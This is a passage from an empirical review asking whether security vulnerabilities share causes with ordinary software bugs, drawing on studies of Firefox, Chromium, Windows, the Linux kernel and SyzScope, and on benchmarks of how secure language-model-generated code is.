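Camilo and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly. They first predicted vulnerable files from length alone, then added the number of earlier bugs and checked whether the prediction fitted better. Their yardstick was the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better and each extra predictor costs two points:

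| Chromium release | Length alone | Length and bugs | Length and past security bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,424.4 | 1,377.4 | 1,402.2 |
| 11 | 3,098.4 | 3,093.0 | 3,095.9 |
| 19 | 2,365.6 | 2,367.0 | 2,358.6 |
| 27 | 2,432.5 | 2,434.4 | 2,286.1 |
| 35 | 1,038.2 | 1,040.0 | 976.4 |

In the last three releases, adding bug counts improved the model's fit by less than the two-point penalty for an extra variable. Adding past security bugs improved the fit every time, and by a lot in releases 27 and 35. This supports the view that vulnerabilities differ in some way from ordinary bugs, though part of the improvement may be circular. Some security bugs in the tracker were also among the vulnerabilities, and a researcher who finds one security flaw in a file has good reason to look there again. The best of these models explained only about a tenth of the variation.

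Controlling for file length can also remove part of a real link between bugs and vulnerabilities. A file may be long because several developers kept adding to it until nobody understood the whole, and that confusion could cause both kinds of flaw. *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, by Shin, Meneely and colleagues, reports that 24 of 28 measures of complexity, change and developer activity distinguished vulnerable files from the rest in both Firefox and Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel. Many of these measures tend to rise with length, so their effects are hard to separate statistically.

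### Rare flaws and short lists

Only 3% of the Firefox files had a known vulnerability, which makes several common statistics look poor. Just 13% of the faulty files were vulnerable, so even a perfect detector of faulty files would have a precision of only 13% for vulnerabilities. The fault model's precision of 9% is not far below that.

To check the effect of rarity, Shin and Williams relabelled randomly chosen faulty files as fault-free until there were as many faulty files as vulnerable ones. Precision for faults fell dramatically, and the same measurements then predicted vulnerabilities better than they predicted faults.

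Correlation coefficients shrink in a similar way. If we score each Firefox file 1 or 0 for faulty and 1 or 0 for vulnerable, the correlation between the two scores is 0.28, which many researchers would call small, although the same table gives an odds ratio of 19. If all 363 vulnerable files had also been faulty, the coefficient would still have been only 0.36.

The two top-20 lists from Chromium are a weak test for the same reason. The five releases compared had between 2,276 and 8,451 files each. Two unrelated lists of 20 would share, on average, about 0.4 files in total across the five releases, or slightly more once we leave out the very short files. If a place on one list made a file five times as likely to be on the other, we would still expect only two shared files in total, with about a one in eight chance of seeing none.

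Another problem is that ranking by density, as the top-20 lists do, favours short files. A 30-line file with one vulnerability has 33 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, so it ranks far above a 600-line file with five vulnerabilities and twelve bugs, which has about 8 per thousand. Yet someone arguing that bugs and vulnerabilities occur together would cite the long file. Shin and Williams asked whether a file had any flaws of each kind, which favours long files.

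Camilo and colleagues also report that the 20 files with the most bugs per line contained at most 1.4% of the later vulnerabilities. An ideal choice of 20 files would have contained 12% on average, and a random choice less than 1%. Bugs per line is therefore a poor guide for an auditor who can check only a few files. The number of bugs may be more useful, since in release 11 the 30% of files with the most bugs contained 60% of the vulnerabilities.

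### Leaving out the clean files

Before their analysis, Camilo and colleagues removed every file that nobody had ever fixed for a bug or a vulnerability. They reasoned that they could infer nothing about those files because no data existed on their quality or security. Removing such files can reverse an association between bugs and vulnerabilities.

To see how, apply the same filter to Firefox. It removes the 8,721 files with neither kind of flaw and leaves 2,330:

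| Firefox 2.0 files left after the filter | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 294 | 1,967 | 13% |
| Not faulty | 69 | 0 | 100% |

Among files selected for having a bug or a vulnerability, having a bug seems to make a file less likely to be vulnerable, because a file without bugs is included only if it is vulnerable. This selection effect, called Berkson's paradox, would appear in any project, whatever the true relationship between bugs and vulnerabilities.

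The effect on Chromium was in the same direction but milder, because Camilo and colleagues compared the number of bugs in each file instead of whether it had any. After the filter, every file without a vulnerability had at least one bug, whereas vulnerable files could still have none. This narrowed the gap between the groups, but the link between bugs and vulnerabilities stayed positive.

The filter removed between 69% and 77% of the files in each release, none of which had a known bug. So in the full codebase, the median file without a vulnerability had no known bugs. The medians that Camilo and colleagues report for the filtered data appear to be natural logarithms. If so, the median vulnerable file in release 5 had six or seven bugs, compared with three or four for the median file without a vulnerability left after filtering. The reported effect sizes of 0.29 to 0.74 therefore probably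 understate the association in Chromium as a whole.

The figure for release 11 changes too. If the ranking covered only the filtered files, the top 30% were about 1,430 of the release's 17,005 files, or 8.4%. Finding 60% of the vulnerabilities in so few files is a strong result.

The filter can't explain the top-20 lists, since a file with no known flaws would not have made either list. It does cast doubt on the finding that bug counts don't improve on predictions from length in the later releases, because that analysis also used the filtered data, where the selection effect works against any positive link between bugs and vulnerabilities. However, many of the removed files may have been short, so putting them back could make length a better predictor too. Only a new analysis of all the files, with length included, would show whether bug counts improve the predictions.

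The time windows may have weakened the Chromium link further. The same group had earlier found that a Chromium vulnerability stays in the code for about two years on average before someone fixes it. Suppose a programmer introduces both a bug and a vulnerability in early 2010. A user reports the bug that summer, and a researcher finds the vulnerability in 2012. The analysis of release 11 would count the bug but not the vulnerability, because its window for vulnerabilities closed in January 2012. In Firefox, both windows covered the same period, so a burst of attention to one file could raise both counts.

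A file with no known vulnerability may contain one that nobody has found yet. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022) traced such hidden vulnerabilities in Mozilla's code and found that they lasted longer in some CWE classes than in others. In the folders for media and inter-process communication, they were more common than reported vulnerabilities. The data is therefore not missing at random, and a longer observation window would probably change which files look vulnerable as well as how many.

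### Windows and two telecoms systems

Outside browsers, the evidence is more indirect. *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, 2010) studied the binaries of Windows Vista, compiled program files that each combine many source files. It tested whether measurements that had already predicted ordinary bugs, including length, complexity, frequency of edits and the number of engineers who had left the company, also predicted vulnerabilities. It didn't compare vulnerabilities with bug counts. Every significant correlation was positive and below 0.3. The strongest was for frequency of edits, at 0.292, closely followed by length.

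They then tried using a list of the other binaries that each binary depends on, which raised the share of vulnerable binaries they could find from about 20% to 40%. They think this worked because dependencies reveal what a program is for. Programs that connect to the internet, for example, use similar components and face similar attacks. But dependencies had also helped predict ordinary bugs in Vista and in Eclipse, a programming tool, so a program's purpose may matter for both kinds of flaw.

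*Challenges with Applying Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2015) repeated the Windows work on two releases, because Microsoft's product teams used models to predict bugs but not vulnerabilities. The results for binaries were similar to those for Vista. But a binary often had more than a million lines, far too many to inspect. The engineers wanted predictions for source files, and these were worse than the predictions for binaries.

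The only very high correlation comes from *Predicting Where Software Systems will be Attacked* (Gegick and Williams, 2008), a small study of 25 components in a commercial telecoms system with 1.2 million lines of code. The number of security failures in a component had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of other failures and 0.43 with the component's length, so length is unlikely to explain the whole link. But testers hadn't necessarily put equal effort into every component, and more testing turns up more failures of both kinds. Gegick and Williams make a similar point, that testers who find many reliability problems tend to find security problems too.

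They also found that labels can be unreliable. Developers had marked only 6 failure reports as security problems. The researchers read the other 1,249, with a security engineer auditing their choices, and found 48 more, so the developers had missed almost nine in ten of the security failures. One likely reason, according to *Which Faults are Security Faults?* (Gegick, Xie and colleagues, 2009), is that developers who don't notice the security implications of a fault are less likely to report it to a security team. Mislabelled reports like these can make bugs and vulnerabilities look more closely related than they are, since some of the "bugs" are vulnerabilities.

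Gegick also worked on a larger study of a Cisco system that used ordinary failure reports to predict which components were vulnerable. As Shin and Williams summarise it, the top 9% of components in its predicted ranking included 57% of the vulnerable ones.

| System and unit | What the model used | Recall | Precision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2.0, files | General measurements, trained on faults | 92% | 9% | Shin and Williams |
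| Windows Vista, binaries | General measurements | about 20% | 67% at best | Zimmermann and colleagues |
| Windows Vista, binaries | Dependencies | 40% | 60% | Zimmermann and colleagues |
| Cisco system, components | Ordinary failures | 57% | 52% | Zimmermann and colleagues, citing Gegick |
| Two Windows releases, binaries | Repeat of the Windows model | about 20% | about 75% | *Challenges with Applying Vulnerability Prediction Models* |
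| Two Windows releases, source files | Repeat of the Windows model | below 20% | below 50% | *Challenges with Applying Vulnerability Prediction Models* |

The models had high recall for Firefox but high precision for Windows. Much of this difference may come from how the researchers trained them. For Firefox, Shin and Williams randomly discarded non-vulnerable or fault-free files until the two groups in the training data were equal in size, which makes a model flag more files. For Windows, Zimmermann and colleagues kept vulnerable binaries as rare in the training data as they really were, so their model flagged a binary only when the evidence was strong. The contrast is therefore weak evidence about whether bugs and vulnerabilities are more closely linked in Firefox than in Windows.

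### Predicting risky changes

Recent research often looks at commits, the individual changes developers submit, instead of whole files. In *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) gathered over a million commits from the Linux kernel and FFmpeg, a video-processing program, and trained models to recognise those that introduced vulnerabilities. Six of the eight model designs they tried came from research on ordinary bugs, and the other two were made for predicting vulnerabilities.

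SimCom, one of the six, scored highest on both projects, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.134 on FFmpeg and 0.031 on Linux. Those scores are low, but random guessing would score only about 0.025 and 0.006 because vulnerable commits are so rare. VCCFinder, which was designed for vulnerabilities, scored 0.071 and 0.013. Signals that point to ordinary bugs, such as the size of a change and the experience of its author, evidently help predict vulnerabilities too. However, all the models were trained on vulnerabilities, so the result doesn't show that the same commits introduce both kinds of flaw.

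Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier studies had left out commits that neither introduced nor fixed a vulnerability. The models' average score on Linux was 0.805 without those commits and 0.016 with them. Leaving them out made prediction look far too easy, whereas the similar filter in Chromium made the link between bugs and vulnerabilities look too weak.

Engineers keep reusing tools made for ordinary bugs. For example, *Raise or Check?* (2026) uses standard measurements for predicting buggy changes to decide how much extra fuzzing (automatic testing with large numbers of unusual inputs) a change should get.

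### From shared files to shared causes

Bugs and vulnerabilities tend to occur in the same files. The link was positive in both Firefox and Chromium, and the Chromium result, which is the main evidence against this claim, came from an analysis that was likely to understate the link. If vulnerabilities came only from programmers overlooking attackers, and such oversights were unrelated to the general quality of the code, we would expect much less overlap than there was in Firefox.

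But this overlap has several possible explanations. Programmers may make one kind of mistake that sometimes causes a bug and sometimes a vulnerability. The file may be long, which leaves more room for both. Testers may have searched it more thoroughly, or developers may have recorded vulnerabilities as bugs. Files are also large compared with many vulnerabilities. According to *The most frequent programming mistakes that cause software vulnerabilities* (2019), about 64% of vulnerabilities in a sample of C programs lay within a single function, so a bug in the same file may be hundreds of lines away and written by someone else.

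Exposure to outside input may be another common factor. In *Strengthening the Evidence that Attack Surfaces Can Be Approximated with Stack Traces*, Theisen, Krishna and Williams found that the 8.4% of Firefox files that appeared in users' crash reports contained 72.1% of the vulnerabilities. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) reports that the 48.4% of Windows 8 binaries that appeared in crash reports contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. Someone who thinks security flaws are bugs could explain this overlap by saying that crashes are bugs too, so both naturally occur in the same code. Theisen and colleagues instead explain it by saying that a crash report shows outside activity reached the code, so an attacker could reach it as well. Both explanations fit the numbers, because code that handles a lot of outside input has more opportunities to fail and is easier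 to attack.

Evidence about what the code does gives some support to the second explanation. *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components*, by Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues, mapped Mozilla's past vulnerabilities to the components of its code. According to Saarland University, where some of the researchers worked, 13 of the 14 components that imported `nsNodeUtils.h` had needed security patches. Importing a file isn't a mistake, so the pattern probably reflects the job those components do. The evidence would be stronger if those components had few ordinary bugs, because that would distinguish exposure from carelessness.

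The studies also provide little evidence on whether the answer depends on the CWE class, because they mostly pool the classes. Firefox, Chromium and Linux are largely written in C and C++, in which memory errors are common, and the Mozilla data in *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* is heavily skewed towards buffer overflows. These vulnerabilities should be the most similar to ordinary bugs. Even so, Camilo and colleagues improved their prediction only slightly by counting bugs linked to crashes, compatibility and regressions separately. The overlap in browsers may be a poor guide to web applications, where a typical vulnerability might be a missing permission check like the one in `download_invoice`.

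## Do they have the same causes, and are they found and fixed alike?

Bugs and vulnerabilities can occur in the same files but have different causes, so some researchers have looked at individual flaws. They trace a flaw to the change that introduced it, check whether reviewers noticed it, and examine the fix. The fix is often the best clue to the cause, because it shows what code was wrong or missing.

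### Missing calls and large changes

Fonseca, Seixas and colleagues, in *Analysis of Field Data on Web Security Vulnerabilities*, read the fixes for SQL injection and for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets his own script into a page that other people open. They classified 655 fixes from six applications written in PHP and 60 from eleven written in Java, C# or Visual Basic. In 76% of the PHP fixes and 63% of the others, developers added a missing call to a function that cleans or converts input. Often the call just turned the input into a number:

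```php
$query = "SELECT title FROM posts WHERE id = " . $id;          /* wrong */
$query = "SELECT title FROM posts WHERE id = " . intval($id);  /* right */
```

Honest visitors follow links that contain numbers, so both lines work for them. A programmer may leave out `intval` because they have never heard of SQL injection, or because they remembered it on forty pages and forgot it on the next. The fix looks the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the programmer overlooked attackers or made a slip. Other programmers clearly did have attackers in mind. Fonseca and colleagues found input filters that developers had adjusted slightly in release after release, as new attacks appeared.

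The programming language mattered too. About half of the PHP vulnerabilities occurred because the code didn't convert a value to a number. Stricter languages make that conversion unnecessary because a variable declared as a number can't hold text. The same rule prevents some ordinary bugs, so loose typing is a plausible shared cause. But the PHP applications were older, and most dated from before these attacks were widely known.

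In the Linux kernel, vulnerabilities often come from large changes. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) covers more than 30,000 commits and reports that those introducing vulnerabilities were much larger than those fixing them. A manual check of 23 large commits found complex, well-reviewed work, such as new interfaces between the kernel and other programs. The paper concludes that vulnerabilities seldom come from isolated mistakes.

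That conclusion goes too far, since a large commit can contain a single wrong line, and the small fixes suggest that many did. The paper also compares these commits with fixes, not with commits that introduced ordinary bugs. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) cites earlier research showing that large changes are more likely to need a later fix of any kind. Size therefore looks like a cause of both security flaws and ordinary bugs, whereas a new interface matters because it gives attackers a way in.

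Some kinds of bugs are less closely related to code size than others. In *Dismal Code*, Mitropoulos, Karakoidas and colleagues (2013) ran the static analyser FindBugs on 115,214 releases of 17,505 Java projects. The number of ordinary coding errors it reported correlated with release size at 0.51. For the most serious security alarms, which include SQL injection, path traversal and cross-site scripting, the correlation was only 0.19. These alarms were also the least closely related to alarms of other kinds.

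Mitropoulos and colleagues point out that a program can grow without accepting more user input, which would explain the weak link with size. Rarity may also explain part of it, since fewer than 4% of the releases had one of these serious alarms, and correlations shrink when one kind of flaw is rare, as they did in Firefox. Some of the suspicious code that FindBugs reports is also harmless.

### What reviewers miss

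In many projects, other developers have to approve a change before it is merged. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared reviews that caught a vulnerability with reviews that missed one in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. They searched the comments on 404,878 reviews for security terms, read the results, and found 516 reviews in which a reviewer had pointed out a vulnerability and the change's author had agreed. They also traced 239 security bugs back to the changes that introduced them, which gave 374 reviews that had missed a vulnerability.

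| Weakness | Caught in review | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous functions, such as C's `strcpy` (CWE-676) | 53 | 0 |
| Resources not released after use (CWE-404) | 71 | 4 |
| Race conditions, where the result depends on which task runs first (CWE-362) | 73 | 10 |
| Wrong calculations (CWE-682) | 65 | 17 |
| Reading or writing outside a memory buffer (CWE-119) | 42 | 16 |
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 9 | 72 |
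| Improper access control (CWE-284) | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release (CWE-672) | 3 | 62 |
| Failure to verify that data is authentic (CWE-345) | 0 | 13 |

Reviewers missed most of the access control flaws, as we would expect if finding such flaws takes special expertise. But they also missed nearly all the cases in which code used a resource after releasing it, and these include memory errors that can crash a program for an honest user. Paul and colleagues think reviewers catch what they can see in a few lines. A reviewer has to follow the code elsewhere to notice that a program has already released some memory, or that nobody has checked a user's permissions. Ordinary bugs can be hard to see for the same reason, though the study didn't include any for comparison.

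The table doesn't give true catch rates, because the two columns come from different searches. The search terms included "race", "overflow" and "strcpy", which favours certain classes of flaw. The standard for counting a flaw as a vulnerability may also have differed. The researchers could classify a resource leak as a security defect if a reviewer spotted it, but if the reviewer missed the same leak, developers might have filed it as an ordinary bug, and the researchers would not have counted it as missed.

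Paul and colleagues also tested which features of a review were associated with catching vulnerabilities. A vulnerability in a change submitted as a bug fix had 4.55 times the odds of being caught, enough to turn an even chance into 82%. The odds were lower when a change touched more directories, and higher when the reviewer had done a large share of the file's earlier reviews. Surprisingly, reviewers with more experience overall missed more vulnerabilities. These are general features of reviewing, so the results fit the view that the same conditions let both kinds of flaw through. But the model included no measure of security expertise, so we can't tell from it whether a specialist would have done better.

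### How long flaws last

Li and Paxson collected 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They estimated each vulnerability's age from the previous edit to the lines that the fix changed. This gives a minimum age, because that edit may have left an older flaw in place. A third of the vulnerabilities were more than three years old, and one in Kerberos, a network login system, had been present for over 21 years.

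The median age was 230 days for SQL injection, 373 for access control errors, 573 for race conditions and 781 for buffer overflows. We would expect the opposite order if ordinary use exposed memory errors and left missing checks hidden. Li and Paxson suggest that web flaws don't last as long because any of a site's thousands of visitors may run into one, and because they are often easier to isolate in the code. The figures also leave out flaws that nobody has found, so a missing permission check that has gone unnoticed since 2005 doesn't raise the median for its class.

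Mitropoulos and colleagues compared security flaws with ordinary bugs by counting how many releases each one stayed in the code. Serious security flaws lasted 2.72 releases on average, and every other kind averaged between 2.1 and 2.9. However, half of the projects had three releases or fewer, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

Over longer periods, projects do seem to gradually fix their old vulnerabilities. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, followed the operating system OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine. Both became less vulnerable, although developers weren't necessarily writing more secure code. That suggests much of the improvement came from removing old flaws.

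### How developers fix them

Li and Paxson also compared the security fixes with more than 6,000 other bug fixes. They used a classifier to identify bug fixes from commit messages and took up to ten from each project. About nine in ten of the commits it picked were bug fixes.

| | Security fixes | Other bug fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of lines changed | 7 | 16 |
| More than 100 lines changed | 6% | about 20% |
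| Only one file changed | 70% | 55% |
| Only one function changed | 59% | 42% |

The Linux kernel supplied hundreds of the security fixes but at most ten of the other fixes, so it affects the security figures more. Security fixes were still typically smaller when Li and Paxson used the median fix from each project. They cite an earlier study of Firefox by Zaman and colleagues as agreeing with them, but Mitropoulos and colleagues cite the same study as finding that security fixes are more complex.

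The size of a fix is weak evidence of what caused the flaw. A programmer can fix a buffer overflow by correcting one number, and `download_invoice` by adding one ownership check. The wrong number was a slip, but the ownership check may be missing because nobody had thought to require it.

Li and Paxson estimated that about 7% of security fixes left part of the flaw in place and 5% introduced new errors. Earlier studies had found that between 9% and 25% of general bug fixes were faulty, but Li and Paxson probably missed some bad fixes, so the figures don't show which kind of fix is more often faulty.

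In Chromium, developers seem to fix security bugs and ordinary bugs at a similar speed. In *Security Versus Performance Bugs*, Rajbhandari, Zibran and Eishita sorted 189,668 closed reports from 2012 to 2020 by their labels and keywords. Among those marked as fixed, the median repair took 303 hours for security bugs, 260 for performance bugs and 309 for the rest. Developers reopened about 1% of each kind.

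The developers who fixed the bugs differed more. Those who fixed security bugs had previously fixed 16 bugs on average, compared with 13 for performance bugs and 6 for the rest. Rajbhandari and colleagues think security bugs are harder to locate and test. But the average counts each developer once, so people who fixed only one or two ordinary bugs could be lowering the figure for that group. The study also sorted bugs loosely, counting the label "Team-Security-UX" as a sign of a security bug, though a report about the wording of a warning might carry it too. Such mistakes would make security bugs look more like other bugs than they are.

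### Ordinary bugs that turn out to be vulnerabilities

These comparisons all assume that developers recognised the vulnerabilities. The best empirical argument that security flaws are just bugs is that many supposedly ordinary bugs may be vulnerabilities nobody has recognised, in which case the label depends more on what people noticed than on the mistake itself.

Zou, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SyzScope*, tested it on the Linux kernel. They started with reports from syzbot, a service that fuzzes the kernel around the clock. When syzbot triggers a bug, it stops at the first symptom and titles the report after it. This makes sense for finding bugs, but the first symptom may not be the worst. One bug, simplified here, made the kernel read past the end of a table:

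```c
actions = table[i].actions;  /* i is too large: syzbot stops here */
a = actions[0];
actions[0] = NULL;           /* writes to an address an attacker can choose */
a->ops->cleanup(a);          /* runs code an attacker can choose */
```

Syzbot reported a bad read. Even if the kernel continues after the read, it will almost always crash on the second line, because `actions` contains whatever lay beyond the table and is unlikely to be a valid address. However, an attacker can fill the neighbouring memory with data she chooses. The second line then works, the third overwrites memory, and the last gives her control of the kernel. Developers took almost four months to fix this bug and never gave it a CVE number.

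SyzScope is a program that searches for such consequences automatically. Zou and colleagues gave it 1,170 bugs whose symptoms looked low-risk, meaning bad reads, warnings and crashes. They left out any bug for which another report already showed a serious effect. The search had three steps:

1. For bugs that developers had already fixed, SyzScope fuzzed variations of the input that triggered the bug, and kept going after the first symptom. About half of the new symptoms came from unrelated bugs, so it used the fix to check that a symptom belonged to the original one.
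2. It examined the code for places where memory under an attacker's control could lead to something worse, such as a bad write or a jump to code of the attacker's choosing.
3. It treated that memory as a set of unknowns and worked out whether any values would make the kernel reach those places.

SyzScope found high-risk effects for 183 of the bugs, or 16%. Of these, 173 let an attacker write to memory improperly, and 42 offered a way to take over the kernel's flow of execution. The starting symptom made a large difference:

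| First symptom | Bugs tested | High-risk effects found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad memory read | 287 | 137 | 48% |
| Warning, failed internal check or crash | 883 | 46 | 5% |

These effects aren't complete attacks. SyzScope assumed that an attacker could put suitable data in the right place, and it didn't try to get past the kernel's other defences. The researchers did write three working demonstrations that took control of the kernel. SyzScope may also have missed some dangerous bugs, because it spent at most eight hours on each bug.

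The label affects how people treat a bug. According to Zou and colleagues, kernel developers took an average of 29 days to fix bugs that syzbot reported as writes outside a block of memory, and 89 days to fix those it reported as reads. Yet nearly half of the bad reads SyzScope tested could lead to something more serious. Repair times may therefore differ because one bug looks more dangerous than another, even when the underlying mistake is the same.

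Labelling a bug as a security flaw late can also leave users exposed. In 2017 or later, Syzbot found a bug that gave attackers full control of most Android phones. Kernel developers fixed it in 52 days, but the fix took more than another year to reach Android's own versions of the kernel because nobody had realised that the bug mattered for security. It got a CVE number, CVE-2019-2215, only after attackers had started using it.

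Zou and colleagues asked for CVE numbers for 32 of the bugs they had reclassified, and had received eight by the time they published. So a bug can lack an official security label even after someone has demonstrated that its effect is serious.

### Flaws without a symptom

All the bugs in the SyzScope study had already caused a warning, a detected memory error or a crash, since that is how syzbot finds bugs. Many vulnerabilities never cause any of these. A fuzzer would miss a weak cipher, for example. It would also fail to detect the missing permission check in `download_invoice`, however many times it called the function, because it has no information about who is allowed to read the invoices.

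Some vulnerabilities don't involve a mistake in the code. Li and Paxson describe one in Crypto++, a library of encryption functions. Its documentation didn't mention a setting that users needed when building the library, and without that setting the library could leak information. The code worked as intended with the setting, but the developers had wrongly assumed that users would know to choose it.

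These flaws can also be labeled as security problems late, as when someone first files a missing permission check as a feature request. We can't tell from SyzScope's results how often that happens, because they cover flaws with a visible symptom, and most of the dangerous ones began with a bad memory access.

### Shared causes by CWE class

The evidence that security flaws and ordinary bugs share a cause is strongest for memory errors. For these, SyzScope supports Torvalds's view that the security problem is just a bug, though developers may not see its consequences at first. Wrong calculations probably share a cause with security flaws too, since they often produce the wrong lengths that lead to buffer overflows.

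Race conditions are a likely but less certain case. Two tasks that interfere with each other can corrupt data with or without an attacker, but none of these studies compares the causes of harmless and exploitable races.

For injection flaws, the answer depends on whether the programmer forgot the protection or never knew about it, and researchers can't tell which from the fixes alone. They would have to check whether the same programmer had protected similar inputs elsewhere.

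The evidence for a shared cause is weakest for missing permission checks, weak ciphers and failures to verify data. Reviewers missed most of the access control and verification flaws in Chromium OS, but they may miss ordinary omissions just as often. None of these studies includes a fair test, which would compare, for example, a forgotten permission check with a forgotten discount in the same shop's code.

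## Does generated code get safer as it gets more correct?

Researchers can give many models the same task, or one model the same task many times, and run functional and security tests on every answer, a comparison that is rarely possible with human code. Models that write more working code generally also write safer code, but the link is uneven, and some of it comes from how benchmarks score broken programs.

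### What would count as an answer

One test is whether the share of working programs that are secure rises with pass@1. Another is whether a single model's working programs are secure more often than its failing ones.

The comparison between working and failing programs is easy to get wrong, because many failing programs barely run. Imagine that a model writes 100 programs for one task. Sixty work, and 36 of those (60%) withstand an attack. Another 20 run but sort their output in the wrong order, and 12 of those (also 60%) withstand the attack. The last 20 crash at once. Here correctness has nothing to do with security, but a benchmark's result depends on what it makes of a crash:

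| How the security check treats a crash | Secure, if working | Secure, if failing |
|---|---|---|
| As secure, because the attack does no harm | 60% | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| As insecure, because the program has no defence | 60% | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| It leaves the program out | 60% | 12 of 20 (60%) |

Mixing easy and hard tasks causes another problem. Suppose the model writes 100 programs for each of two tasks, and none of them crash:

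| Imagined task | Working programs | Secure, if working | Failing programs | Secure, if failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Hard | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Both | 100 | 68 (68%) | 100 | 32 (32%) |

Within each task, working programs are no safer than failing ones. When the tasks are pooled, working programs look twice as safe, but only because most of them come from the easy task.

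Comparisons between models have a similar weakness, because a company that trains a better coding model may also train it separately on security. The two scores can then rise together even if the skills are distinct. The cleanest test would be to collect many answers by one model to one task, drop those that don't run, and check whether the correct ones are secure more often than the incorrect ones. Benchmarks usually publish averages over all their tasks instead.

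### No model above 15%

*DualGauge* describes each of its 307 tasks in words, without starting code. Each task has about six functional tests and six security tests on average, and a program must pass all of them to count as both correct and secure. Ten models attempted every task in Python, C++ and JavaScript. GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, had the highest secure-pass@1 in each language, at 14.8% in Python, 8.4% in C++ and 8.0% in JavaScript.

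The published rates are enough to work out how often working and failing programs were secure, assuming that all the rates cover the same programs. These are the results for Python:

| Model | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 | Secure, if working | Secure, if failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.6% | 14.8% | 38% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.9% | 10.2% | 30% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.3% | 8.7% | 28% | 21% |
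| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3% | 8.4% | 27% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 29.5% | 7.2% | 24% | 19% |
| Codestral-22B | 27.5% | 4.5% | 16% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.4% | 5.6% | 20% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27.3% | 6.9% | 25% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.5% | 5.1% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.8% | 6.5% | 37% | 15% |

For all ten models, working programs were secure more often than failing ones. The same was true in C++ and JavaScript, except that none of Codestral's JavaScript programs was both correct and secure. But the gaps were mostly modest, and differences in task difficulty could explain them.

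It is also unclear how DualGauge treats broken code. The paper says that a program passes a security test if the attack doesn't have its intended effect. But a language model judges the security tests, and its instructions are to fail a program that has no defence, even if the attack doesn't work. A program that is too broken for the attack to work would therefore pass under the paper's rule but fail under the judge's instructions if it has no defence.

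Across models, the share of working programs that are secure mostly rises with pass@1, as we would expect if security came with correctness. The exception is Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote the fewest working programs, but they were secure almost as often as GPT-5's. Haiku's rate is based on only about 20 secure programs.

The 15% ceiling partly reflects strict scoring. On a sample of security tests that people had also labelled, the judge accepted only 86% of the results people had called secure. If its errors were independent, a perfectly secure program would pass six tests only about 40% of the time. Errors probably cluster on certain programs, so the actual figure is likely to be higher, but the judge may well make every model look less secure than it is.

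DualGauge's functional scores are low largely because the output took the wrong form, such as an unrequested JSON wrapper or the wrong type of exception. This was true of 14 of the 15 functional failures the researchers examined. Pass@1 therefore partly measures how well a model guesses an unstated format, which has little to do with avoiding ordinary bugs.

The ceiling also applies only to models working alone. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reached 24.3% in Python with GPT-5.4.

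### Larger models

DualGauge concludes that security levels off well before the largest models, while correctness goes on improving. Its own figures for two families of models, again in Python, don't clearly show this:

| Model | pass@1 | Security rate | Secure, if working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.4% | 6.7% | 5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.3% | 15.4% | 18% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.4% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% | 23.2% | 27% |
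| Gemma-3-1B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 14% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 13.3% | 30% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27.6% | 20.2% | 24% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27.3% | 19.6% | 25% |

The security rate of the Qwen3 models rises with each increase in model size, and so does the share of their working programs that are secure. For Gemma-3, security and correctness both level off at 12 billion parameters. Both families support the idea that security and correctness improve together more than they support DualGauge's conclusion. However, the numbers are small. Even the largest Qwen3 model wrote only about 25 programs that were both correct and secure.

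The results by CWE class are harder to fit to any view. If models most easily avoid flaws that honest users can run into, they should do well on division by zero and badly on permission checks. On average, the ten models' Python programs passed 65% of the tests for division by zero (CWE-369) and 71% for unchecked list positions (CWE-129), compared with 44% for path traversal and 31% for weak encryption (CWE-327), which fits this prediction. But they passed 90% for improper authorisation (CWE-285), one of the highest rates. Perhaps the task descriptions stated who should have access, which would make the check an ordinary requirement. Some classes also have very few tests, and the rates include programs that didn't work.

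### Missing knowledge or inconsistent use

DualGauge infers that models know how to write secure code but don't apply the knowledge consistently. Its best evidence comes from reading failed programs. Of ten that mishandled input, nine contained a guard that didn't cover the attack.

A partial guard can also be a sign of partial knowledge. One program in the study tried to keep users inside a folder by joining the folder's name to the name they supplied, roughly like this:

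```python
path = os.path.join("/srv/files", name)
```

If `name` is `/usr/bin`, Python silently drops the first part of the path, and the program lists the contents of `/usr/bin`. Whoever writes this line has realised that the path needs confining, but may not know that `os.path.join` does this when a name begins with a slash.

The researchers also argue that if the models lacked knowledge, longer reasoning or specialised training on code should have helped, but neither did reliably. The argument about reasoning seems backwards. Longer reasoning lets a model check its work but doesn't supply facts it never learned, so it should help most when the problem is inconsistency.

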